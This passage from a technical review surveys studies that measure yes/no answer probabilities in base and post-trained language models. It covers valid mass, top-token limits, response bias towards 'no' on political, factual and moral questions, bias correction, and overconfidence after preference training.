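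For base models, a few-shot prompt, such as the one with two solved examples that Ansari used, serves the same purpose as a prefill. With yes/no questions, the examples should include both answers, since a model may copy whichever it has just seen. Comparing a few-shot base model with a post-trained model that has no prefill would be misleading, as Ansari's figures show. When the task was to name a number from 1 to 30, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had a valid mass of 0.969 with two examples, while the post-trained version had 0.211 without a prefill. Much of the missing probability was on openings such as "Sure", so the gap is not good evidence that post-training damaged the model's ability to name a number. A prefill removes the difference caused by these openings, although the two prompts are still not identical.

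### A matched comparison with random integers

Ansari used this design to study 18 open-weight model lines with at most 8 billion parameters. Each model had to give a random whole number from 1 to N, with N set to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100, but the same steps would work for yes/no questions. Ansari computed the probability of every number with the formula above, so the results have no sampling error. As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 answers from Qwen3-0.6B in one condition, and 14.4% were valid, close to the computed 15.0%.

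Seventeen of the lines had both a base and a post-trained version. Mistral-7B was dropped because its post-trained version did not stop after the number, and Gemma-2-2B was dropped because its post-trained version had a valid mass of only 0.026 even with the prefill. In the remaining post-trained conditions, valid mass at N = 30 ranged from 0.211 to nearly 1.

For the 15 remaining pairs, Ansari normalised the probabilities and measured their total variation distance from a uniform distribution:

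distance = ½ Σ_n |P(n) / valid mass − 1/N|

Distance from uniform is the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. At N = 30 it can be at most 0.967. All 15 post-trained models were further from uniform than their base versions. Gemma-3-4B's distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966, and its post-trained version gave the number 17 a probability of 0.9996. SmolLM2-1.7B changed the least, from 0.145 to 0.260.

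The favoured number varied among the post-trained models. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. In Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 0.178 to 0.0004, while the probability of 15 rose to 0.993. Most of the post-trained models almost never chose 1 or N and rarely chose multiples of 10. Base models chose 1 and N about 33% to 60% as often as the numbers in between, and chose multiples of 10 about as often as expected by chance.

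So post-training can create a strong preference between answers even when the question gives no reason to prefer any of them. The same could happen with yes and no, but we can't tell from the integers which word would become more likely. Ansari also used only one main prompt.

Valid mass has to be checked before distance from uniform. The base version of Mistral-7B, which was excluded, had a valid mass of only 0.027, yet its distance of 0.061 was the lowest in the study and would have made it look like the best random number generator. The base version of OLMo-2-7B, the most uniform of the remaining models, had almost the same distance (0.063) and a valid mass of 0.995.

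### A yes share from one percent of the probability

Suppose a model gives yes a probability of 0.006 and no a probability of 0.004. The yes share is 0.60, the same as for the invented base model with a valid mass of 0.10, but anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6% of this model's full answers could be yes.

If the valid mass is m and the yes share is s, the fraction of yes among all answers lies between ms and ms + (1 − m), a range of width 1 − m. This assumes that when an answer opens with yes or no, that is also its conclusion. The next table gives the range for a yes share of 0.60, along with cut-offs that researchers have used for valid mass or similar measures.

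| Valid mass | Possible fraction of yes answers | Used as a cut-off by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6% to 99.6% | |
| 0.10 | 6% to 96% | Ansari |
| 0.50 | 30% to 80% | Guo and colleagues |
| 0.90 | 54% to 64% | Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* |
| 0.99 | 59.4% to 60.4% | |

Small mistakes also matter more when valid mass is low. If the researcher forgot to count the spelling " No" with a leading space, and that spelling has a probability of 0.005, the correct yes share in the example is 0.40, which reverses the lean. With a valid mass of 0.99, the same mistake would change the yes share by less than 0.01. Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because the error need not be random. For instance, a model may answer directly only when a question resembles a quiz.

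The split can still be informative when valid mass is low. Guo and colleagues examined a confidence score in the software library lm-polygraph, which is computed by asking a model whether a proposed answer is true or false. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ in three Qwen3 models. The probability of "True" alone ranked correct answers slightly worse than chance, with an average AUC of 0.47. Normalising it against "False" raised the AUC to 0.86, about as good as a version with a prefill (0.87). The number forecasts, by contrast, had stayed at chance even after normalisation. Comparison with known outcomes distinguished the two cases. A question such as whether the state should ban boxing has no known outcome, so a researcher can't use this test to show that a low-mass yes share is informative.

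### When an interface shows only the top tokens

Open-weight models give the whole next-token distribution. Commercial interfaces that give probabilities usually return only the most likely tokens, often 5 or 20, and "yes" or "no" may be missing from the list.

Montero-Porras and colleagues studied how much models take from or contribute to a common pool in economic games. They requested the top five tokens at each position and called the total probability of the valid answers among them "coverage". If coverage was below 0.90, they flagged the case and left it out of any analysis that needed the full distribution. They never filled in missing values. If a yes/no question has a coverage of 0.90 and yes makes up 0.60 of the covered probability, the true yes share must lie between 0.54 and 0.64, even if all of the unseen probability belongs to one of the two words. However, the rule removes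 the questions on which a model tends to hedge or refuse, so an average over the rest describes only the questions it answers readily.

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, had models answer survey questions as members of groups in 59 countries and requested the probabilities of the top 20 tokens. When some answer options were missing from those 20, the team divided the remaining probability equally among them, but gave none of them more than the least likely valid option that did appear. They then normalised the probabilities over all options. If no valid option appeared, they gave every option the same probability.

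This method can create a false even split between yes and no. Suppose yes appears with a probability of 0.002, no is missing and r is 0.01. The cap sets no to 0.002 as well, so the yes share becomes exactly 0.50, whatever its true value. The share is also 0.50 if neither word appears. A base model that rarely answers yes or no would then look neutral, and its post-trained version would seem to have acquired opinions, even if only its valid mass had changed.

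At the other extreme, the method can make a model look less certain than it is. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.95, "no" is missing, r is 0.001 and the least likely of the 20 listed tokens has probability 0.0001. The method assigns 0.001 to "no", so the log-odds are 6.9. But a missing token can't be more likely than the last one on the list, so if "no" has only one spelling, the true log-odds are at least 9.2. In post-trained models, this upper limit on a missing token's probability can be very low. In the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B that Kim and No measured, the twentieth most likely first token had an average probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Reporting such bounds is safer than filling in a single number.

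Some of the newest models restrict access even to the probabilities of the top tokens. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log-probabilities or let users turn reasoning off. In October, OpenAI released a Decisions API, which returns typed answers from GPT-6 Luna. A typed answer alone does not show how much probability lay outside the permitted options.

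Older OpenAI models give more access to log-probabilities. Montero-Porras and colleagues got them from GPT-5.1 and three versions of GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. Users in an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, also got them from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, but requests for two or more alternatives per token often produced server errors. Some requests returned only the probability of the token the model had written. If that token is "No" with probability 0.98, P(yes) can be at most 0.02, and that bound is often tight enough to use. If the token is "It", the researcher learns almost nothing about the probability of "Yes" or "No".

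Without log-probabilities, researchers have to sample answers and count them. With 100 samples and a true yes fraction of 0.60, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. But sampling lets researchers read hedges, refusals and preambles in full and classify them, instead of excluding them by renormalizing over yes and no.

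## Whether post-training favours yes or no

When most of a model's probability falls on yes and no, researchers can ask whether post-training favours one of the two words. Under the training objective, it could favour either, depending on which answers the raters reward more.

Three research teams compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 family of open-weight models, and got different results. On political attitudes, the average yes share fell after post-training, but one or two questions account for most of the fall. On factual questions, post-training made the answers more balanced between yes and no. On moral dilemmas, only the post-trained version leaned towards "no".

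### Political attitudes

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) had models predict how Swiss politicians would answer a questionnaire. Each prompt was a chat in which one politician had already answered 60 policy questions with yes or no, for example on raising the retirement age. The last message asked for the same politician's answer to one of seven attitude statements. The team did this for 192 members of the Swiss parliament. Their bias score is the average yes share minus the percentage of politicians who actually said yes, so it measures how closely a model matches this population. The 60 examples also address the problem of low valid mass, since without them "yes" and "no" were usually not among the base models' ten most likely tokens.

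| Model | Mean yes share, base | Mean yes share, post-trained | Standard deviation, base | Standard deviation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.8% | 44.4% | 23.3 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.2% | 50.4% | 9.0 | 41.0 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.0% | 9.9% | 0.0 | 24.8 |

Post-training moved both Llama models towards no and OLMo slightly towards yes. The base OLMo had answered no every time, though it did not always do so with fewer examples in the prompt. Subtracting the bias scores from the yes shares shows that the politicians themselves said yes about 54% of the time. The smaller Llama's yes share went from about 4 percentage points above the politicians' to about 10 below, and the larger one's went from about 2 above to about 3 below.

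Post-training reduced how often the 70B model favoured yes by more than it reduced the mean yes share. The base model favoured yes in 70% of its predictions and the post-trained version in 53%, a drop of 17 points, while the mean yes share fell by only 5 points. The base model's yes shares were mostly just above one half, so a small decrease was enough to change which word was more likely.

The averages also hide large differences between questions. One statement was that children do best if a parent gives up work outside the home to look after them, and 30% of the politicians agreed. Post-training cut the 70B model's yes share on this statement from about 51% to about 3%, which moved its bias from +21.0 to −26.5. This statement accounts for the whole fall in the 70B model's average, since its yes share on the other six rose by about 2 points on average.

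The results for the statement that digitalisation "offers significantly more opportunities than risks" make a general preference for "no" look even less likely. About 89% of the politicians agreed with the statement. Post-training raised the 70B model's yes share from about 65% to 90%, but lowered the 8B model's from about 62% to 16%. A fixed preference for one word would have moved the yes share in the same direction on every question. It is harder to tell whether the models' stances changed, because the 50 paraphrases that Haller and colleagues wrote for each statement all kept its meaning. A reversed statement, where the same stance requires the opposite answer, would have been a better test.

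The larger spread after post-training partly reflects better prediction. If a model can tell from the first 60 answers which politicians will agree, its yes share should be near 100% for some of them and near 0% for others. The 70B model's accuracy at predicting individuals rose from 54.5% to 83.9%, and the 8B model's from 48.8% to 64.1%. A perfect predictor would have a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points on these questions, so the base model's 9.0 mostly shows that it could hardly tell the politicians apart.

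But on the parenting statement, the post-trained 70B model was extreme without being informative. Its accuracy was 70.1%, exactly what it would get by answering no for everyone. The post-trained 405B model got 90.2% right on the same statement with a bias of only +2.2, so the other answers contained useful information.

### Factual questions

Political statements have no answer key, but questions of fact do. With equal numbers of questions whose correct answers are yes and no, a model without a response bias should say each word about half the time. (An imbalance could also come from mistakes that happen to fall on one side, but a strong and general one is hard to explain that way.)

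*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) found a moderate lean towards "no" across 12 models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families. The models answered four balanced sets of yes/no questions, which covered sums (ARITH); reading comprehension (bAbI); properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun (COMPS); and what follows from a described situation (EWoK). The main prompt had a one-line instruction and two solved examples.

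Their measure of bias is the distance between the model's fraction of yes answers and one half. It runs from 0 to 0.5 and does not show the direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was smaller after post-training on all four sets:

| Question set | Bias, base | Bias, post-trained | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARITH | 0.203 | 0.159 | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| bAbI | 0.410 | 0.131 | 59.0% | 86.6% |
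| COMPS | 0.185 | 0.036 | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| EWoK | 0.305 | 0.122 | 65.9% | 75.0% |

A bias of 0.410 means that the base model gave the same word on 91% of the bAbI questions. After post-training, the figure was 63%.

An earlier paper, *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), also reports the direction of the bias. Bhatt and Ivanova subtracted the number of no answers from the number of yes answers and divided by the number of questions. They tested 16 models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families on COMPS and EWoK. When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned towards yes on COMPS, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned towards no on EWoK. Adding an instruction and two examples made MPT lean towards no on COMPS too.

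Post-trained models were less biased towards one answer than their base models, by 0.04 to 0.17 on average, on a scale where 1 means always giving the same word. Within each family, base and post-trained models leaned the same way when given the same questions and prompt. In these families, the choice of questions and prompt influenced the direction of the lean more than post-training did.

### Subtracting the bias

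Bhatt and Ivanova's 2026 correction is simple. They set aside a small calibration set, half with the correct answer yes and half with no, and calculate the average log-probability of each word over it. They then subtract these averages from the log-probabilities on every other question. In terms of log-odds,

corrected log-odds = log-odds − average log-odds on the calibration set

Suppose the average log-probability is −3.0 for yes and −1.0 for no. On a new question, yes has −2.0 and no has −1.2, so the uncorrected answer is no. Subtracting the averages gives +1.0 for yes and −0.2 for no, so the corrected answer is yes. The answer changes because the model gave yes a much higher probability than it usually does, though still a lower one than it gave no. This correction works because the calibration set is balanced. If the model's knowledge raises the log-odds on questions whose correct answer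 is yes about as much as it lowers them on questions whose correct answer is no, these effects cancel in the average, leaving the response bias.

A hundred calibration questions were enough for stable results. On bAbI, the correction raised the base Llama model's accuracy by 28.9 points to 87.9% and the post-trained model's by 2.1 points to 88.7%, which cut the gap between them from almost 28 points to 0.8. The gap on EWoK shrank from 9.1 points to 3.0, and on ARITH and COMPS the corrected base model was slightly ahead of the corrected post-trained one. On these four sets, most of the apparent gain in knowledge or reasoning from post-training was therefore a reduction in response bias.

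The correction rarely works outside the conditions in which it was calculated. Bhatt and Ivanova took the averages from one model, question set or prompt and applied them to another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain. About 10% of transfers between models succeeded, even within a family, as did about 10% between prompts and 22% between question sets. These rates include multiple-choice and other question types as well as yes/no. Using another model's averages slightly increased the bias on average.

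Corrections that need no labelled questions are less reliable. One is to replace the question with "N/A" and treat the resulting probabilities as the model's bias. On bAbI, this raised the base Llama model's accuracy by 11.8 points, well short of 28.9. In the 2025 paper, Bhatt and Ivanova tried subtracting the log-probabilities the model gives yes and no when its only input is the token that marks the beginning of a text. With two examples in the prompt, this removed a little over half of the average bias on COMPS. On EWoK, it reversed the bias and left it about the same size.

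This makes the method hard to use on opinions. Nobody can assemble a calibration set of moral questions where the correct answer is yes for half of them, and averages from a factual set will probably not transfer to moral questions. Subtracting the average over the opinion questions themselves would be worse, because it assumes that an unbiased model would lean to yes as much as to no on that list. If the list consisted of proposals the model opposes, the correction would erase a real stance.

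### Moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, had no answer key, so they asked about the same choice in opposite ways. For example, they asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and also whether to stay in the meeting instead. A model with a stance on that choice should not say no to both questions.

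The first study compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the post-trained Llama 3.1 with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. A second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas to separate a preference for "no" from a preference for doing nothing. A third used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The yes–no bias on the Reddit cases was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

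Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that Cheung and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3.1 in their fourth study: the base version, which had only been through pretraining; the chat version; and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chat version had a strong bias towards "no" and inaction. The base version and Centaur had neither bias, though Dolan gives no figures for the size of the differences.

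Centaur is a useful control because it also went through further training. If any fine-tuning on questions and answers could create a lean towards "no", Centaur should have had it too. This suggests that the lean came from something in the chat training, perhaps the demonstrations or the raters' preferences. Maier, one of the three researchers, told Dolan that tuning the model towards what its developer and users considered good behaviour had induced the biases. The published conclusion is only that there is some evidence for this. That caution seems right, since the comparison covers one model family and treats its chat training as a single step.

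A preference for "no" is easy to confuse with a preference for inaction, because "no" is often the answer that means doing nothing. The two preferences favour different answers when "yes" means doing nothing. 404 Media gives the example of someone with a job they hate that helps many people, who can be asked "Do you stay?" The four models made the altruistic choice 99.25% of the time on average when it required no action, as in that question, and about half the time when it required action.

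A more recent benchmark, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), cannot separate a preference for saying "no" from a preference for doing nothing. It has two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, for example, a friend is with a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have them put the deer down. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. "No" leads to opposite outcomes in the two versions, but means doing nothing in both.

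Eight post-trained models said no to both versions of a dilemma in 6% to 55% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 49% and the 70B model in 11%. The smaller model was also further towards no in the Swiss questionnaire. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, saying no to both versions in 6% of dilemmas and yes to both in 23%.

### Post-trained models without a base version

Several other studies tested only post-trained models, so they can't show what post-training changed. They do show whether a lean towards "no" is common enough among these models to be the usual result of post-training.

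Tjuatja and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in 2024. They looked for response biases found in human surveys, including acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) summarises the results. Nine models answered 2,578 pairs of questions and mostly did not show the human pattern. Models trained with human feedback reacted less to the changes in wording that bias people, but more to changes that should not matter.

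Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, points out that only 176 of those questions concerned acquiescence, and that they used phrases such as "wouldn't you say", after which either "yes" or "no" can be ambiguous. The models were also from the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation.

Braun ran a larger test on five newer models with tasks based on legal texts. A neutral prompt asked the model to choose between two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void" for a contract clause. A yes/no prompt asked "Is this clause valid?", so that "no" took the place of "Void". In English, the yes/no prompt raised the share of negative answers by 15 to 41 percentage points. The number of negative answers rose by 31% to 203%, but these percentages are harder to compare because they depend heavily on how often each model chose the negative label under the neutral prompt. There was no consistent pattern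 in German or Polish.

Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The evidence is a further prompt, "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", to which four of the five models also answered "no" more often than they had chosen "Void". But "no" here means that the clause is valid, so it should be compared with "Valid". Llama 3.1 8B chose "Valid" 2,915 times in the neutral prompt but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,390 times.

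Adding up Braun's counts for the "agree" and "disagree" questions gives a fairer test of whether a model favours yes or no. A model that held the same view under both wordings and had no preference for either word would say "no" to exactly one question in each pair, so 50% of its answers would be "no".

| Model | Second label, neutral prompt | "No", yes/no prompt | "No", agree and disagree prompts together |
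|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 51% |

Four of the five models said yes too often across the "agree" and "disagree" questions, and GPT-4o was close to even. Every model rejected the first label more often, whether that meant answering "no" to the "agree" question or "yes" to the "disagree" question. So Braun's data show that a yes/no format changes the verdict, but they are weak evidence for a preference for the word "no". "Do you disagree" may also be a confusing question.

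In 2026, Hasan and colleagues found that some models lean strongly to yes and others strongly to no. They wrote 14,320 questions about what follows from statements with words like "probably" and "might". For example, if Savir is probably going to be at the party, is it true that he might be there? The correct answer is yes, but it becomes no if the question asks whether it is false instead. They measured each model's accuracy separately on the questions whose correct answer is yes and on the rest, and used the lower of the two as its score, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only 9 of 29 models beat chance.

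Yes-no bias persists in newer models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. It split the bias into effects of word, position and verdict, and found at least one of them in every configuration.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The subject matter of the questions probably explains part of the disagreement. A fixed push towards "no" changes an answer only if the model's probabilities for yes and no were already close, so the same push can change answers to moral questions without changing answers to easy factual ones.

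In an invented example, the push lowers the log-odds of yes by 1 both before and after post-training. The base model's knowledge moves the log-odds by only 0.5 in the correct direction. Its log-odds are −0.5 when the correct answer is yes and −1.5 when it is no, so it always says no and has the maximum bias of 0.5. Post-training lets the model use its knowledge better, which raises the 0.5 to 4. The log-odds are now +3 and −5, so every answer is correct and the measured bias is zero. But on a dilemma where the model's knowledge favours neither side, the log-odds are −1 and the yes share is 0.27 in both wordings.

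So a fall in bias like the one in Bhatt and Ivanova's table could occur even if the push towards "no" never changed. Their measure counts answers, so it depends on both the size of the push and how well the model tells the two kinds of question apart. The correction term estimates the push more directly, and comparing it between a base model and its post-trained version would be more informative than comparing counts.

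Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) provide evidence in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* that uncertainty matters. They first sorted questions by whether a model knew the answer, believed a wrong one or had no relevant knowledge. For yes/no questions, they avoided the words yes and no by asking the model to choose among a statement, its negation and "I don't know". They presented these options in three different orders and kept only the questions on which the model made the same choice each time.

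They then asked each question both in a yes/no format and as a choice between two options with the same content. The four post-trained models in the first experiment, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, favoured the negative answer more in the yes/no format. In the main experiments, the difference was greatest when the model had no relevant knowledge. Offering an "I don't know" option or supplying the relevant text generally reduced the difference, while asking the model to reason step by step tended to increase it.

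Lee and colleagues found something similar with moral questions. They selected 218 dilemmas on which a language model playing five kinds of moral philosopher had given conflicting answers. The eight tested models said no to both versions of these dilemmas 30% of the time on average, compared with 12% for a random sample of the excluded dilemmas.

This explains why a post-trained model can look balanced on facts and biased on dilemmas. It doesn't explain why the base Llama in Cheung and colleagues' study had no lean, since a base model with the same push should have leaned too. Post-training seems to have added something, at least on moral questions. The push may also vary with the subject, given how badly corrections transfer between question sets.

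Differences in prompting are a less convincing explanation. The 60 answers in Haller and colleagues' prompts and the two examples in Bhatt and Ivanova's show the model which words to use and roughly how often, which might hide a bias that appears when a question stands alone. But Bhatt and Ivanova's 2025 study tried both kinds of prompt, and the post-trained models were less biased on average with either. Removing the examples therefore does not reproduce the moral result on factual questions. (For base models, the prompts without examples are hard to interpret anyway. Bhatt and Ivanova compare the log-probabilities of yes and no however small the two are, and valid mass may well have been low.)

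Examples do affect individual results. When Haller and colleagues replaced the politicians' real answers with random ones, a model's predictions remained about as stable across paraphrases, but some biases changed sign, including the base 70B model's bias on the statement about the environment. The last example in the prompt influenced the results especially strongly. A bias score from a single arrangement of examples should therefore not count as a property of the model. No one appears to have compared base and post-trained models on the same moral dilemmas with and without examples.

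The lack of an answer key matters more for Haller and colleagues' results than for Cheung and colleagues'. With balanced facts, half the answers should be yes, and with opposite wordings of a dilemma, the two yes shares should add up to 1 whatever the model's view. Both designs therefore have a known result for a model with no response bias. The Swiss questionnaire has only the politicians' answers for comparison, so a model that disagrees with them about childcare gets the same score as one that tends to avoid the word "yes". This makes the fall in Llama's average yes share the weakest of the three results as evidence about response bias.

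The studies support the claim that chat training can add a lean towards "no" on contested moral questions, though the only direct evidence is one comparison of Llama 3.1 versions. They do not support a general rule that post-training makes models say no.

### Which stage moves a stance

If a change in the yes share does reflect a change of stance, the stance could have changed at any stage of post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances through the stages and found that supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change. They sampled five free-text answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", rather than using yes/no probabilities. GPT-4o then classified the answers as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. In a check of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's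 classifications 92% of the time.

Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and on Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic tasks with model-written answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from Llama-3-3B by 0.38, and the change was almost complete after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The same base model thus acquired different stances from different demonstrations, as expected, because the training loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the demonstrators do. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote the responses and tended to avoid taking sides.

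Preference optimisation changed the models' stances less than fine-tuning had. With a widely used preference dataset, DPO moved the stance probabilities on abortion, immigration and climate change by at most 0.13, PPO (a reinforcement learning method) by up to 0.20, and SimPO (a relative of DPO that has no reference model) by up to 0.27. These changes are not negligible, but Bhatia and colleagues argue that preference optimisation rarely realigns the stances set by fine-tuning. They think this is because the preferred and rejected responses in such datasets mostly take the same side, which leaves little reward gap between stances for training to amplify. When they built a dataset in which the two responses clearly differed in their values, preference optimisation did change the models' stances, by amounts that depended on the algorithm.

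These results also show how a change of stance can look like a change in word preference. A model that becomes more supportive of immigration should answer no more often when asked whether to stop it, and yes more often when asked whether to admit more people. If a questionnaire mostly proposes restrictions, the average yes share would fall even if the model had no preference for the word "no". The neutral answers that WildChat encourages would probably lower the valid mass instead, because few of them begin with "yes" or "no".

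## How post-training makes the split more extreme

A post-trained model's yes share is often much closer to 0 or 1 than its base model's, whether it favors yes or no. Post-training can concentrate probability even when no answer is better than the others. In Ansari's random-number test, all 15 post-trained models spread their probability less evenly than their base versions did. Opinion questions have no answer key to show whether a yes share of 0.01 is too extreme, so the clearest evidence of overconfidence comes from factual questions.

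### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why pretraining should produce factual calibration. Suppose a base model answers many two-choice questions with 70% confidence but gets only 60% of them right. Its average cross-entropy loss on them is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% on all of them would reduce the loss to 0.673. This adjustment is easy because it depends only on the model's own confidence and needs no new knowledge about any question. Pretraining reduces this loss, so it should already have made the adjustment.

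Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They also assume, plausibly but without proof, that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement. Because a model writes one token at a time, it can adjust its confidence in an answer only if it can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give that answer. This should be easy when the answer is a direct yes or no, since the first token settles it, but it is much harder when the model has to work through a problem first.

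Supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss, so the argument for calibration still applies to questions like those in its training data. Reinforcement learning and DPO use different objectives that don't necessarily penalize overconfidence, although the theory doesn't rule out calibration after such training.

To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question they sampled 50 responses, grouped them by meaning and used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and most of those were overconfident. In one family built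 on Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

Step-by-step reasoning also broke calibration, sometimes in the opposite direction, by making the model underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common answer from a base model that reasoned step by step was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the samples.

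Earlier papers reported that post-training harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) credits the finding to several of them, including *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

### Measuring overconfidence

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of correct answers:

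ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions with 95% confidence and gets 80% of those right, then answers the other 40 with 70% confidence and gets 65% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5% = 11%. But a low ECE does not make the confidence useful. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping from Meaning* that a model that always gives 50% on a balanced set of two-way questions is well calibrated but no better than chance.

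*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The last two columns below, calculated from the paper's counts, show what fraction of the answers with at least 95% confidence were wrong. A calibrated model would get at most 5% of these answers wrong.

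| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Wrong at 95%+ confidence, base | Wrong at 95%+ confidence, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.7% | 37.8% | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2% | 40.0% | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8% | 26.2% | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.7% | 26.4% | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6% | 37.1% | 4% | 23% |

All five base models met this standard, and none of the post-trained ones did. The number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35, partly because the post-trained models gave many more answers with high confidence, including correct ones.

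The increase in ECE probably overstates the change in confidence. The post-trained models were 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate in this test, and lower accuracy raises ECE even if confidence stays the same. For Llama 3.1 8B, the drop in accuracy could account for about 10 of the 24 points. Averaging over tokens may also inflate the measured confidence of a model that surrounds its answer with predictable words.

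The chat template also contributes to the increase in confident errors. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B. The base models made 63, 92 and 18. Removing the template therefore eliminated about half of the increase over the base model for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. These counts do not support the paper's conclusion that the changed weights explain most of the increase.

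### Which stages cause it

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration after each stage of one post-training pipeline for Llama 3.1 8B. It used the probabilities of the answer letters, which is close to how researchers measure yes and no. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 25.1% after DPO, and 25.2% after further reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

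The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is mixed. *Know When You’re Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning cut Qwen3-4B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.3% to 3.4%, whereas DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, made confidence less reliable. But *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning tended to raise the probabilities of most outputs, whether or not their quality had improved. The data may explain the difference, since repeated passes over a small dataset can push a model towards certainty.

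Besides the amplification that a small β produces, preference training has a bias towards confidence. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, reward models often give higher scores to high-confidence responses, whether or not they are correct.

For models that reason before answering, an extreme split may have little to do with post-training. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) looked at responses to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, sampled before any reinforcement learning on the task. The final answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 97.6% to 99.9% of them. The reasoning has usually reached an answer by that point, so the last token only repeats it. A yes share of 0.99 after one chain of reasoning therefore doesn't show how often the model would answer yes, which has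 to be estimated by sampling several chains.

### Fewer ways to continue

Post-training narrows ordinary text as well as answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor:

branching factor = exp(H / N)

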